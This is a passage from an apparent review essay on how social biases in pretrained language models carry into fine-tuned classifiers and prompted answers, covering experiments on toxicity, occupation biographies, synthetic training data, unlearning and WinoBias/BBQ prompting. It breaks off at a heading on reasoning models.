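To test whether fine-tuning data cause most of the disparity, Steed and colleagues deleted comments that mentioned the identity terms, first only the toxic ones and then all of them, and trained new classifiers. With a pretrained model, the pattern of disparities barely changed. Its correlation with the original pattern was 0.99 after they deleted the toxic comments and 0.93 after they deleted all of them.

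The pretrained classifier treated the word "gay" much as before, even though none of its training comments contained it. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned from abusive uses of the word on the web. Their model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic.

Deletion removed the pattern only when the model had no pretraining. The next table shows the correlation with the original disparities for all four combinations.

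| | All comments kept | Every mention of the terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The table's top row suggests that the fine-tuning data hardly matter, while its first column suggests that much of the pattern does not need pretraining. Both can be true because the web and the Wikipedia comments contain the same prejudice, and a classifier can learn it from either one. A few mentions of a term in the fine-tuning data were enough for a model without pretraining to develop the same disparities as a pretrained one.

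When a disparity survives one of the earlier interventions on the pretrained model, the pretrained association may still be capable of causing it, because the fine-tuning data can supply the same association. To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers have to alter the pretrained model and fine-tune it on data free of the stereotype. Steed and colleagues did this for toxicity but do not report doing it for occupations, so their claim that pretrained associations matter little is less secure for occupations than it appears from the regression.

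The finding also makes it harder for developers to identify the source of bias. A developer who cleans the training data or debiases the pretrained model, and sees no improvement, could wrongly conclude that the part they changed had been harmless.

### Why some edits to the data work better

Steed and colleagues also rebalanced the biographies by discarding some with the more common pronoun in each occupation until the numbers were equal. The disparities barely changed, with a correlation of 0.94. They argue that the share of she/her biographies is only a proxy for the stereotypes in a dataset. Discarding some biographies of female nurses, for example, doesn't change how the remaining ones describe female nurses.

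Orgad and colleagues got a different result with the same model and dataset. They summed the absolute gaps in true positive rates across all occupations. Rebalancing reduced the sum from 2.39 to 1.60 with no loss of accuracy, but most of that reduction was in the output layer and disappeared with retraining.

They trained for longer and at a higher learning rate, but that is probably not the explanation, since rebalancing also cut the total from 3.09 to 1.62 when they froze RoBERTa and trained only an output layer. A more likely explanation is that their biographies still contained names and pronouns. Pronouns help a classifier guess the occupation in the original data but not in balanced data, so a classifier trained on balanced data should rely on them less. Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns, so rebalancing had less bias to remove.

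After Orgad and colleagues removed names and gendered terms, a simple probe still predicted a person's gender correctly from RoBERTa's representation 68.8% of the time, down from 90.7%. Among nurses, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men. Such words also carry information about the job, so they are difficult to delete without making a classifier less accurate.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the main experiments with BERT and got similar results, including the failure of rebalancing. They then removed 75 more words that BERT placed close to "he" or "she", which reduced the disparity for every occupation in the pretrained model. But this does not show that the fine-tuning data had caused the disparity. If they also removed the words from the test biographies, as seems likely, the classifier no longer received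 the cues that would trigger an association, whether it was learned in pretraining or fine-tuning.

For toxicity, adding examples has worked better than deleting them. Elsafoury and colleagues took comments about one group, added versions about other groups with the same label, and trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the larger set. By their count, this improved all three of their fairness measures in seven of nine combinations of model and attribute (gender, race or religion). For RoBERTa, the gap between religious groups in the share of toxic comments detected fell from 0.16 to 0.003. Applying SentDebias before fine-tuning mostly did not help.

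The contrast with deletion makes sense because, in the swapped comments, "Muslim" appears in toxic and harmless comments as often as "Christian" does. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity therefore makes mistakes, which training corrects. If a developer deletes every comment containing the word, training has no examples that could correct a prejudice learned from the web. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, though, because Elsafoury and colleagues created their test comments by the same swapping.

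Task data can also carry a stereotype through its labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that associated African American English with toxicity. Correcting the labels worked better than automatically debiasing a classifier trained on the faulty ones. If annotators had labeled harmless comments as toxic because of the dialect they were written in, a classifier that reproduced those judgments would look accurate on a test set labeled by the same annotators. Steed and colleagues acknowledge that prejudiced labels could have distorted their measures too.

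All of these experiments use small masked models and English text. Steed and colleagues used a single pretrained model, so they could not test whether models with stronger associations do more harm. They also had a lot of task data. A classifier fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of labeled examples has many chances to learn or unlearn a stereotype, whereas a prompted model has almost none. Their result may not hold for every change made before fine-tuning, since *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* reports mitigation that carried over to later tasks.

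### Training text written by a model

The task data discussed so far came from people. Developers now often supplement such data with text generated by language models, which gives pretrained associations another route into a classifier. The generated examples contain the language model's stereotypes, and the classifier learns them during fine-tuning.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; conference version 2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained causal model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 3,600 biographies of people in six occupations. The baseline used only real biographies, half of men and half of women. In the other versions, biographies that Llama itself had written made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total.

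Some prompts for the synthetic biographies named a gender, a culture or a person. Others described a man and a woman in the same workplace and requested a biography of "the outstanding one". A neutral prompt asked only for a biography of, say, a dentist.

With every type of prompt and at every proportion, the fine-tuned model became better at identifying men's occupations and worse at identifying women's. The comparative prompts widened the gap most. The model's recommended salaries rose for both genders, but more for men. The differences between men and women were statistically significant on both tasks (p = 0.0047 for salaries), although the paper mostly shows their size in charts.

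With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every occupation except architect, yet training on them still lowered accuracy for women. In the regression by Steed and colleagues, a higher share of she/her biographies was associated with better recognition of women. Having more biographies of women did not help here, which supports their view that counts are a poor proxy for what a model learns from a dataset.

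In a parallel experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on survey answers it had given in the role of people from different cultures. When these synthetic answers made up 10% or 20% of the training data, the model generally became better at detecting hate speech, offensive language and spam. But even a small share made it worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults.

The gender effects grew over several rounds of fine-tuning, each with a fresh sample of real biographies and a 50% share of synthetic ones. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy eventually declined for both.

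This intervention on the training data shows that text from a model can create or widen a disparity. The researchers did not first probe Llama for its associations, so the study does not trace a particular association from pretraining through the synthetic text to the task. By contrast, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the association but no applied task. They simulated organizations that train a shared model without pooling their data and found that a biased share of one third was enough to shift the model's CrowS-Pairs score.

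The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, behaved like Llama, and the salary gap generally widened with size. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 biographies with synthetic ones. Recommended salaries then fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose women more often for jobs. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model also shifted in women's favor. The researchers suggest that post-training had made GPT-4o-mini more likely to favor underrepresented groups and that the synthetic data reinforced this. They did not test that explanation, but if it is right, a model can pass on what it learned in post-training as well as the stereotypes in its pretraining text.

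In these experiments, each model learned from its own output, but developers often train a smaller student model on a larger teacher's output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the student may exaggerate the teacher's social biases, and *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) offers some indirect support. Students trained to imitate debiased teachers often relied more than their teachers on spurious correlations, cues that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. Those cues were not specifically social stereotypes, but the result suggests that testing only the teacher for bias is not enough.

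## Changing the association before the model is adapted

When Steed and colleagues debiased RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, its associations weakened but its errors stayed much the same. Their method left most of the pattern of associations in place, so a more thorough method might have had more effect. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues used a more forceful method on newer models in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (2025; since revised and retitled *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*) and found that disparities usually fell. Most of the reductions were small, and something other than weaker associations may have caused them.

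### What an intervention can show

When researchers fine-tune a debiased model and an unmodified copy on the same data, any consistent difference between the two classifiers must come from the debiasing, but not necessarily from the weaker association. Debiasing may also have made the model less accurate, and an inaccurate model can look fair. For example, Arzaghi and colleagues prompted Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to judge credit applicants without training it for the task. It was right 30% of the time and gave each prediction to men and women at the same rate. A model that gave everyone the same answer would also have equal rates.

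Checking overall accuracy may not be enough to detect the damage debiasing does to a model. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) reports that debiasing tended to make models worse at language modeling but had little effect on performance on language understanding tasks. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) suggests that such results may be unreliable, because a benchmark with few sentences containing gendered or stereotyped words will mostly miss the damage. It found that benchmarks consistently underestimated the effects of debiasing.

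Debiasing can also change behavior unrelated to the stereotype, because the weights it adjusts serve many purposes. The best control is a copy of the model given the same amount of extra training without the debiasing.

A null result is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have relearned the association from the task data, as RoBERTa was able to do.

### Balancing two answers

Arzaghi and colleagues adapted a technique called unlearning, which other researchers had developed to make models forget harmful or private content. They trained each model on questions such as "Who are wealthy?", each with a stereotyped answer s ("men") and an anti-stereotyped answer a ("women"). For a question x, training minimizes

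L = λ₁ · log P(s | x) − λ₂ · log P(a | x) + λ₃ · [P(s | x) − P(a | x)]² + λ₄ · KL

The λs set the weight of each term. The first term lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, and the second raises the probability of the anti-stereotyped one. The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from its original predictions on a separate set of questions, so that it keeps its general abilities.

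Without the squared term, training would continue to lower the probability of "men" after the two answers had become equally likely, and the model would end up with the opposite bias. This happened in two of the three models when the researchers left the term out. On questions about poverty, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to about 0% in Gemma-2 and from 71% to 1% in Phi-3, but only from 78% to 70% in Llama-3.1.

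With all four terms, the three models ended between 45% and 53% on the poverty questions, where the stereotyped answer is "women". On the wealth questions, Llama-3.1 moved closer to an even split, but Gemma-2 went from favoring women to favoring men, at 57.5%, and Phi-3 went from almost exactly even to 57% for men. The method therefore made Gemma-2 and Phi-3 slightly more stereotyped about wealth on average, although it removed most of their stereotype about poverty.

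### Employment, income and credit

All three models were post-trained causal models, with between 2 and 8 billion weights. Arzaghi and colleagues tested them on three datasets of personal records:

- 22,835 people in Utah, to predict who had a job
- 48,842 people from a US census dataset, to predict who earned more than $50,000
- 1,000 German credit applicants, to predict who was a good risk

They turned each record into text that included the person's sex. In one setup, the frozen language model converted this text into an embedding, and a logistic regression used the embedding to make the prediction. In the other, they used LoRA to train the language model to answer yes or no.

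The table shows demographic parity before and after unlearning. This is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women who received a positive prediction.

| Model and use | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, frozen | 8.4 → 7.1 | 30.2 → 29.9 | 7.9 → 7.3 |
| Gemma-2, frozen | 7.1 → 5.4 | 30.3 → 30.1 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Phi-3, frozen | 7.5 → 6.3 | 30.3 → 30.2 | 3.8 → 2.4 |
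| Llama-3.1, LoRA | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma-2, LoRA | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3, LoRA | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The researchers also measured disparities between men and women in accuracy and in equalized odds, which compares error rates among people with the same true outcome. Across the three measures, unlearning reduced the disparity in 47 of 54 comparisons and increased it in seven. The median change was a reduction of about 6% with frozen embeddings and 4% with LoRA.

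These figures are far below those in the abstract of the first version, *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, which reported a 94.9% reduction in an association and an 82% reduction in a disparity. The 82% reduction was for Llama-3.1's frozen embeddings on the employment data, and it required both unlearning and a second intervention, in the task data. Unlearning alone reduced that disparity by about 15%.

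Unlearning removed most of the models' association between women and poverty, but a gap of about 30 points remained in their income predictions. A logistic regression trained on the records without a language model had a gap of 32.6 points. The records alone are enough to produce a disparity of this size, much as the biographies were for RoBERTa.

Demographic parity can also be a misleading target. In the Utah data, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, so a perfectly accurate classifier would show a gap of 10 points. All the classifiers in the table already had smaller gaps than that before unlearning.

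Accuracy hardly changed on employment and income, so lost accuracy cannot explain the improvements there. On the credit dataset, Phi-3's answers show that one constant prediction is right for 30% of applicants, so the opposite prediction must be right for 70%. None of the LoRA classifiers did as well as that constant prediction, so neither Phi-3's large improvement on this dataset nor Llama-3.1's large deterioration deserves much weight.

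With LoRA, unlearning produced small improvements in demographic parity and equalized odds in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Arzaghi and colleagues report p = 0.019 for each metric, which corresponds to a one-sided test that treats the nine results as independent. The consistency is encouraging, but the three models share the same datasets, so the p-value overstates the evidence that the improvements are real.

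### Hiding an association

A debiased model may still contain the association in a form that the usual probes miss. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) looked for such hidden associations in BERT and ALBERT after three kinds of debiasing in *How Far Can It Go?*. One was SentDebias, the method from the RoBERTa study. Another, Context-debias, retrains the model so that its vectors for stereotyped words are at right angles to those for gendered words. The third pretrains the model on text that includes gender-swapped copies of sentences.

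For their own probe, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the vectors of explicitly female words, such as "queen", from those of explicitly male words, such as "king". They then applied it to words like "nurse" and "engineer". If the vectors contained no stereotype, the classifier should assign these words their stereotyped gender only about half the time.

| Version of BERT | WEAT-style effect size | Pronoun score | Probe accuracy | Gender gap in biography task |
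|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.135 |
| SentDebias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.132 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.140 |
| Gender-swapped pretraining | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.132 |

Which method appeared to work depended on the measure. Context-debias greatly improved the effect size but worsened the pronoun score, which measures how strongly occupations favor "he" or "she". SentDebias did not change the effect size but did well on the pronoun score.

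SentDebias barely reduced the accuracy of the new probe, but it cut the probe's average confidence from 0.20 to 0.02, where 0 means complete uncertainty. The gender signal was much weaker but still present. Fine-tuning can give a weak signal more weight, so a classifier may still use an association even if the association score is small.

Tokpo and colleagues conclude that such methods can hide bias instead of resolving it. That fairly describes SentDebias, but it cannot fully explain why the biography gap stayed the same. The gap did not fall even when Context-debias removed much of what the probe could detect, or when gender-swapped pretraining lowered the probe's accuracy in ALBERT from 83% to 63%. Tokpo and colleagues suggest that Context-debias covers too few of the words that matter in the task. The classifiers may also have relearned the association from the biographies.

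SentDebias had one clear success: it reduced the average change in BERT's prediction after the gender in a biography was swapped from 0.051 to 0.007. In this setup, though, the method removed gender from the representation of the whole text just before the classifier used it. It therefore worked partly by filtering the classifier's input, which doesn't correct what the model had learned about occupations.

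The revised study by Arzaghi and colleagues includes a similar check. After unlearning, they tested the models on CrowS-Pairs and on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, neither of which they had used in training. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers narrowed by 31% and 38% for Llama-3.1, by 25% and 47% for Gemma-2, and by 5% and 10% for Phi-3. The effect of unlearning thus extended beyond the training questions, though only slightly in Phi-3.

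Phi-3 was the only model whose disparities fell in all 18 comparisons, although one might expect it to have improved least if weaker associations had caused the fairer predictions. Three models are too few to settle the question, and Arzaghi and colleagues say they have not established a direct relationship between association scores and fairness on the tasks.

### Debiasing during an earlier task

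*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, offers better evidence that debiasing can survive later training. They too used RoBERTa. They first fine-tuned it to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on group terms such as "Muslim":

loss = prediction error + α · Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the change in the model's prediction when the researchers remove the term w from the text. The later fine-tuning on new data used no penalty.

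Jin and colleagues included a control that the unlearning study lacks, a model that went through the same first step without the penalty. The table gives their scores on 77,000 sentences built from templates. The score adds up how far each group term's false positive rate is from the overall rate, so lower is fairer. The data came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

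| First step → final task | No first step | Ordinary first step | First step with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

The penalty clearly had a lasting effect when both steps used posts from Gab. When the dataset changed between steps, most of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech. In the drop from 20.0 to 12.2 from Stormfront to Gab, the middle column shows that the penalty contributed 1.8 points, less than the variation between runs.

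Another experiment trained a model to classify biographies and then to resolve pronouns. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences on WinoBias was 10.5 points after ordinary biography training and 9.3 after debiased biography training, but only 8.0 without that first step. Applying the penalty during the final hate speech task worked far better than applying it beforehand, with scores of about 4 to 5, but it requires a developer to know which terms to penalize and to repeat the work for each task.

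Freezing the debiased layers, a plausible way to make the effect last longer, helped when the final task used Gab but made the disparities worse when it used Stormfront. It also made both classifiers less accurate. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the task properly and relies more on crude cues.

They also examined why the penalty's effect lasted. The penalty had reduced both the influence of group terms on predictions and the gradient of that influence, which determines how quickly further training can change it. The model was therefore slow to start relying on those terms again during ordinary fine-tuning. This is a plausible explanation for why a debiasing effect would survive, but the researchers did not test it by altering the gradient separately.

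However, the experiment does not trace a stereotype from pretraining. The penalty acted on a hate speech classifier's use of group terms, and the classifier may have learned some of that use from the hate speech data. The researchers also did not measure RoBERTa's associations beforehand.

### Further pretraining on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, took the opposite approach, giving RoBERTa a political slant and looking for its effects. They continued its pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, then fine-tuned each version on the same data to detect hate speech and misinformation.

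Feng and colleagues measured the models' political slant by having them respond to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. The test has critics, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that its statements are vague and its scoring is unclear.

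The right-leaning news model did slightly worse than the left-leaning one at detecting hate speech against all seven minority or disadvantaged groups in the study, including Black people, Muslims and women. It did slightly better at detecting it against Christians, men and white people. The differences ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. In misinformation detection, left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while right-leaning models did the reverse.

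The Reddit models fit the pattern less well. The right-leaning one did better only on hate speech against white people, and its largest deficit, 2.5 points, was on hate speech against men. It was also the least accurate of the four at detecting misinformation, so some of its apparent bias may just reflect a worse model.

Since the starting model and the task data were the same, the partisan text must have caused any consistent differences. But that text changed much more than the model's politics. Right-leaning and left-leaning sites cover different events and use different vocabulary, and a model trained on more text about an outlet's favorite topics may be better at spotting errors in its articles. A political opinion also differs from an association between a group and an attribute. Still, the study shows that text used before fine-tuning can affect a classifier trained on tens of thousands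 of labeled examples, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the task data alone determine its behavior.

### Comparison with the RoBERTa result

These findings conflict less with the null result of Steed and colleagues than they seem to. If debiasing had reduced the gender gap they measured for surgeons by 5%, roughly the typical result for unlearning, the ratio would have fallen only from 1.3 to about 1.29, and their correlations would not have revealed the change.

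The association in the unlearning study also matched the tasks more closely. The training questions were about gender and money, and the tasks were to predict employment, income and credit risk from records that stated the person's sex. The biographies given to RoBERTa contained only indirect cues to gender. Many of these cues also describe the job, and a classifier could still use them after gender directions were removed from the model's vectors.

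SentDebias may have been too weak. Tokpo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover the stereotype almost as well after SentDebias as before. They also object that the pronoun test in the RoBERTa study could overstate how much the stereotype had weakened, because SentDebias mainly alters the pronouns. This objection is weaker and has only limited support in their own data. When they reversed the test and predicted stereotyped words from gendered ones, SentDebias still had the lowest bias score.

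Relearning from the task data probably matters too, because fine-tuning can undo some of the effect of debiasing and bring a stereotype back. Steed and colleagues take the lasting effect of debiasing in an earlier task as support for their view, since it shows that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned before.

In the employment task with Llama-3.1's frozen embeddings, adding a copy of every training record with the sex reversed reduced the gap only from 8.4 to 8.0 points, and unlearning alone reduced it to 7.1. Doing both reduced it to 1.4, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Similarly, RoBERTa's toxicity classifier lost its original pattern of disparities only when it was not pretrained and its training data had no comments that mentioned the groups.

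The combination did not always narrow the gap. It reduced Llama-3.1's employment gap only from 5.1 to 5.0 points with LoRA, and it barely changed the income gap in frozen embeddings. Income records contain other information that differs between men and women, such as working hours, so reversing the stated sex leaves much of the pattern intact.

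## Prompted models resolving pronouns and answering questions

Fine-tuning can overwrite an association or teach it again from the task data. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so associations might carry over more reliably. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this by having models work out whom a pronoun refers to and answer questions about people. Prompted models linked the same occupations with the same gender as they did without a prompt, with correlations of at least 0.94. The size of the disparities was much less stable.

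The gender results first appeared in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024). The later paper added other groups, longer prompts and more attempts at debiasing.

### WinoBias and BBQ

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain a pronoun and two people named by occupation. The 40 occupations come from US labor statistics and range from carpenters (2% women) to secretaries (95%). *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives examples of the two types of sentence:

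- "The farmer knows the editor because he is really famous."
- "The accountant met the janitor and wished her well."

In the janitor sentence, grammar rules out the accountant as the person "her" refers to. A model that relies on stereotypes may still choose the accountant, because most US accountants are women and most janitors are men. In the farmer sentence, grammar allows either reading. Sivakumar and colleagues call such sentences ambiguous and give "Unknown" as the correct answer in their example prompts. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues meant them to be answerable with some knowledge of the world, in this case, that people know an editor because the editor is famous. A disparity on these sentences can therefore reflect a failure of understanding as well as a biased guess.

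For other groups, Sivakumar and colleagues used a shorter version of *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which tests for nine kinds of bias with multiple-choice questions. In one item, a girl and a boy stay after math class to talk to the teacher, and the model is asked "Who is bad at math?" The correct answer is "unknown". A longer version of the item settles the question by adding that one of them found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing. Each item also comes with the opposite question, "Who is good at math?", so that always picking the girl is not mistaken for this stereotype.

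### Measuring the same thing twice

Sivakumar and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They first let each model continue a text freely and recorded which of two occupations it favored. Then they gave the same model a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options.

They scored both with one measure, *occupation selection bias*:

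selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation with a male pronoun − rate with a female pronoun

Suppose a model chooses "physician" in 70% of sentences with a male pronoun and 40% of those with a female one. Its selection bias for physicians is 70 − 40 = +30 percentage points. A negative score means the model links the occupation with women. The overall disparity is the average absolute value of the 40 occupations' scores, so +30 and −30 average to 30 instead of 0. WinoBias has a male-pronoun and a female-pronoun version of each sentence, so a model that ignored the pronoun's gender would score 0.

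The correlation of at least 0.94 is an across-group correlation, calculated over the 40 occupations within each model. It was about as high in versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning.

The BBQ results cover only Llama 3 8B and only questions that can be answered from the text. They also use a different score, based on how often the model chose a group when asked negative questions. Without examples in the prompt, the correlations were 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. Most were higher with three examples.

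The correlation for age is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only two classes, old and non-old, with five random seeds each. A straight line always fits two points, so the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the prompted and unprompted models agree on which class fares worse and the seeds vary little. BBQ has 11 labels for religion, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that the correlation differs between categories because of their representation in the training data and the cultural norms attached to them, but the number of classes could produce the same pattern. They present only the categories with statistically significant results, which leaves out disability, race and gender identity.

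### Evidence in the sentence

Llama 3 8B, prompted without examples, had a disparity of 48.69% on ambiguous sentences and 7.30% on unambiguous ones, which contain a grammatical clue. The weights and prompt were the same in both cases. The table compares the models' own continuations with their prompted answers. It omits Mistral because its published disparities for prompted answers are identical to those of Llama 3 8B, presumably because of a copying error.

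| Model | Ambiguous: continuation → prompted | Unambiguous: continuation → prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% → 48.7% | 27.7% → 7.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4% → 17.1% | 5.6% → 2.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7% → 45.4% | 19.2% → 11.0% |

In Llama 3 8B and Falcon, prompting reduced the disparity only in sentences where grammar determined the answer. The question seems to have helped these models use the evidence without weakening the stereotype they relied on without it. Llama 3 70B also improved on ambiguous sentences. It may have inferred more answers from world knowledge or just chosen "Unknown" more often. The paper reports accuracy only for unambiguous sentences, so its results cannot show which.

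Older systems also mostly relied less on stereotypes when the text gave more evidence. The neural system that Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 26.6 points higher on stereotyped than on counter-stereotyped sentences when the sentences were ambiguous, and 13.5 points higher when they were unambiguous. Parrish and colleagues found that when BBQ's text left a question open, up to 77% of a model's wrong answers matched the stereotype. When the text gave the answer, models were at most 3.4 points more accurate if that answer fit the stereotype. A developer who tests only on complete, well-written inputs could therefore underestimate the bias a model shows on messages that leave a lot unsaid.

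### Examples and step-by-step reasoning

Sivakumar and colleagues next gave Llama 3 8B 20 to 100 worked examples. Some sets had stereotyped answers, some had counter-stereotyped answers, and mixed sets had both kinds plus ambiguous sentences answered "Unknown". The table shows the results for examples about occupations that do not appear in WinoBias.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Disparity | Correlation with continuations |
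|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| 100 stereotyped | 96.2% | 26.5% | 0.97 |
| 100 counter-stereotyped | 88.0% | 16.8% | 0.90 |
| 100 mixed | 80.9% | 16.8% | 0.90 |

The counter-stereotyped and mixed examples cut the disparity by about 40%, but they also made the model less accurate. The mixed examples may have taught it to answer "Unknown" too often, which would lower both the disparity and the accuracy.

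Disparity was lowest, about 15%, with 100 counter-stereotyped examples that used WinoBias's own occupations and concentrated on those with the strongest bias. With these examples, the bias for many occupations, including carpenter and construction worker, reversed on unambiguous sentences but kept its usual direction on ambiguous ones. The overall correlation stayed above 0.9 despite this partial reversal on half of the test, probably because the larger disparities on ambiguous sentences dominated the average.

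Shorter prompts had little effect. With 3 to 30 examples, Mackraz and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 regardless of what the examples contained. Stereotyped examples produced slightly smaller disparities than counter-stereotyped ones at every length, the opposite of the later result. A few balanced examples therefore do not reliably reduce bias.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sivakumar and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to reason step by step, added that reasoning to the prompt, and then asked for a final choice. The correlation was again 0.98. Their table shows the disparity rising from 27.79% to 34.41%, although they describe the results as fairer than those from ordinary prompting. Accuracy on counter-stereotyped sentences fell from 91% to 83%.

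### Prompts that ask for fairness

Asking models to be fair did little to reduce bias. A request to promote gender equality lowered Llama 3 8B's disparity from 27.79% to 25.83%, but telling the 70B model to attend only to grammar and ignore stereotypes raised its disparity from 9.88% to 11.81%. Having the 8B model explain possible stereotypes or reconsider its answer left it slightly more biased. When Mackraz and colleagues told Falcon to embrace misogyny, its disparity changed more, rising from 28% to 40%. The correlations stayed at 0.92 or higher whether prompts encouraged fairness or bias.

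Two other strategies had large effects. One replaces terms in the question with neutral placeholders and then prompts the model again with the original terms, to encourage it to reason from the facts. The other begins the prompt with false generalizations that reverse a stereotype, such as the claim that all flutists are men and all drummers are women.

| Model | No debiasing | Placeholders | Correlation | Reversed stereotypes | Correlation |
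|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79% | 5.67% | 0.69 | 18.05% | −0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88% | 5.98% | 0.88 | 28.96% | −0.80 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23% | 17.98% | 0.93 | 15.48% | 0.87 |

Placeholders cut the disparity in Llama 3 8B by about four fifths. They also reduced it in the other two models, but strong correlations remained there, as in Mistral (0.95). In Falcon, the reduction came with a drop in accuracy from 93% to 77%.

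Prompts that stated reversed stereotypes reduced bias in Llama 3 8B but overcorrected Llama 3 70B. The 70B model became 99% accurate on counter-stereotyped sentences but only 83% accurate on stereotyped ones, and its disparity tripled. A developer who chose this prompt after testing it on the 8B model would have increased bias by using it with the 70B model. Replacing "all" with "most" worked better in the 8B model, reducing its disparity to 9.33% and slightly raising its accuracy. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect, so the content of the reversed stereotypes mattered.

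These results are hard to describe as "more" or "less" transfer, because the correlation reflects only the pattern of a model's bias, not its size. Without debiasing, all three models in the table had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. But Falcon's prompted disparities were 96% as large as those in its own continuations, compared with 75% for Llama 3 8B and 45% for Llama 3 70B.

### How surprising is a correlation of 0.94?

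Sivakumar and colleagues sensibly use one measure throughout. If they had found no correlation, they could not have blamed mismatched measures, as researchers in earlier studies could.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models, which score answers during post-training, on StereoSet and on WinoGender, a pronoun test similar to WinoBias. The models' rankings on the two tests were not consistent (correlation of 0.38, p = 0.15), although both test for gender bias.

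But the shared measure also makes a high correlation much easier to obtain, because the same weights process the same sentences twice, with only the surrounding format changed. For BBQ, the supposedly task-free text ends with a phrase like 'When asked, "Who is a rude guest?", the answer is', which is effectively question answering. Sivakumar and colleagues first tried a prompt less like the task, "The person who ran away from the police was", but the model gave generic answers such as "guilty", and they abandoned the wording. Their results are closer to showing consistency between two ways of asking than an association that carries over from one setting to another. That consistency was not guaranteed, since instructions could have changed the models' behavior more than they did, but it is a weaker finding than the word "transfer" suggests.

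Both sets of answers also resemble US employment figures. Any two measures that reflect the fact that most carpenters are men and most secretaries are women will correlate. A stricter test would first account for each occupation's share of women, as Steed and colleagues did with biographies, and then check whether a model's departures from that pattern persist under prompting.

Four models are also too few to show that models with stronger associations do more harm. Llama 3 8B had the largest disparity in its own continuations, at 36.9%, but a smaller disparity than Falcon or Mistral when the prompt included three examples.

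Sivakumar and colleagues say that they demonstrate correlation and make "no claims about causality". Yet they recommend building fairer pretrained models as the most direct solution, which implies that weaker associations would cause less harm. The closest they come to testing causation is a small experiment on Mistral's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with its average value reduced the disparity in the model's continuations from 34% to 27% and made the model more accurate. But they report the effect only on continuations. Repeating the measurement on the prompted questions would have tested whether weakening the association reduces the harm.

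### Reasoning models

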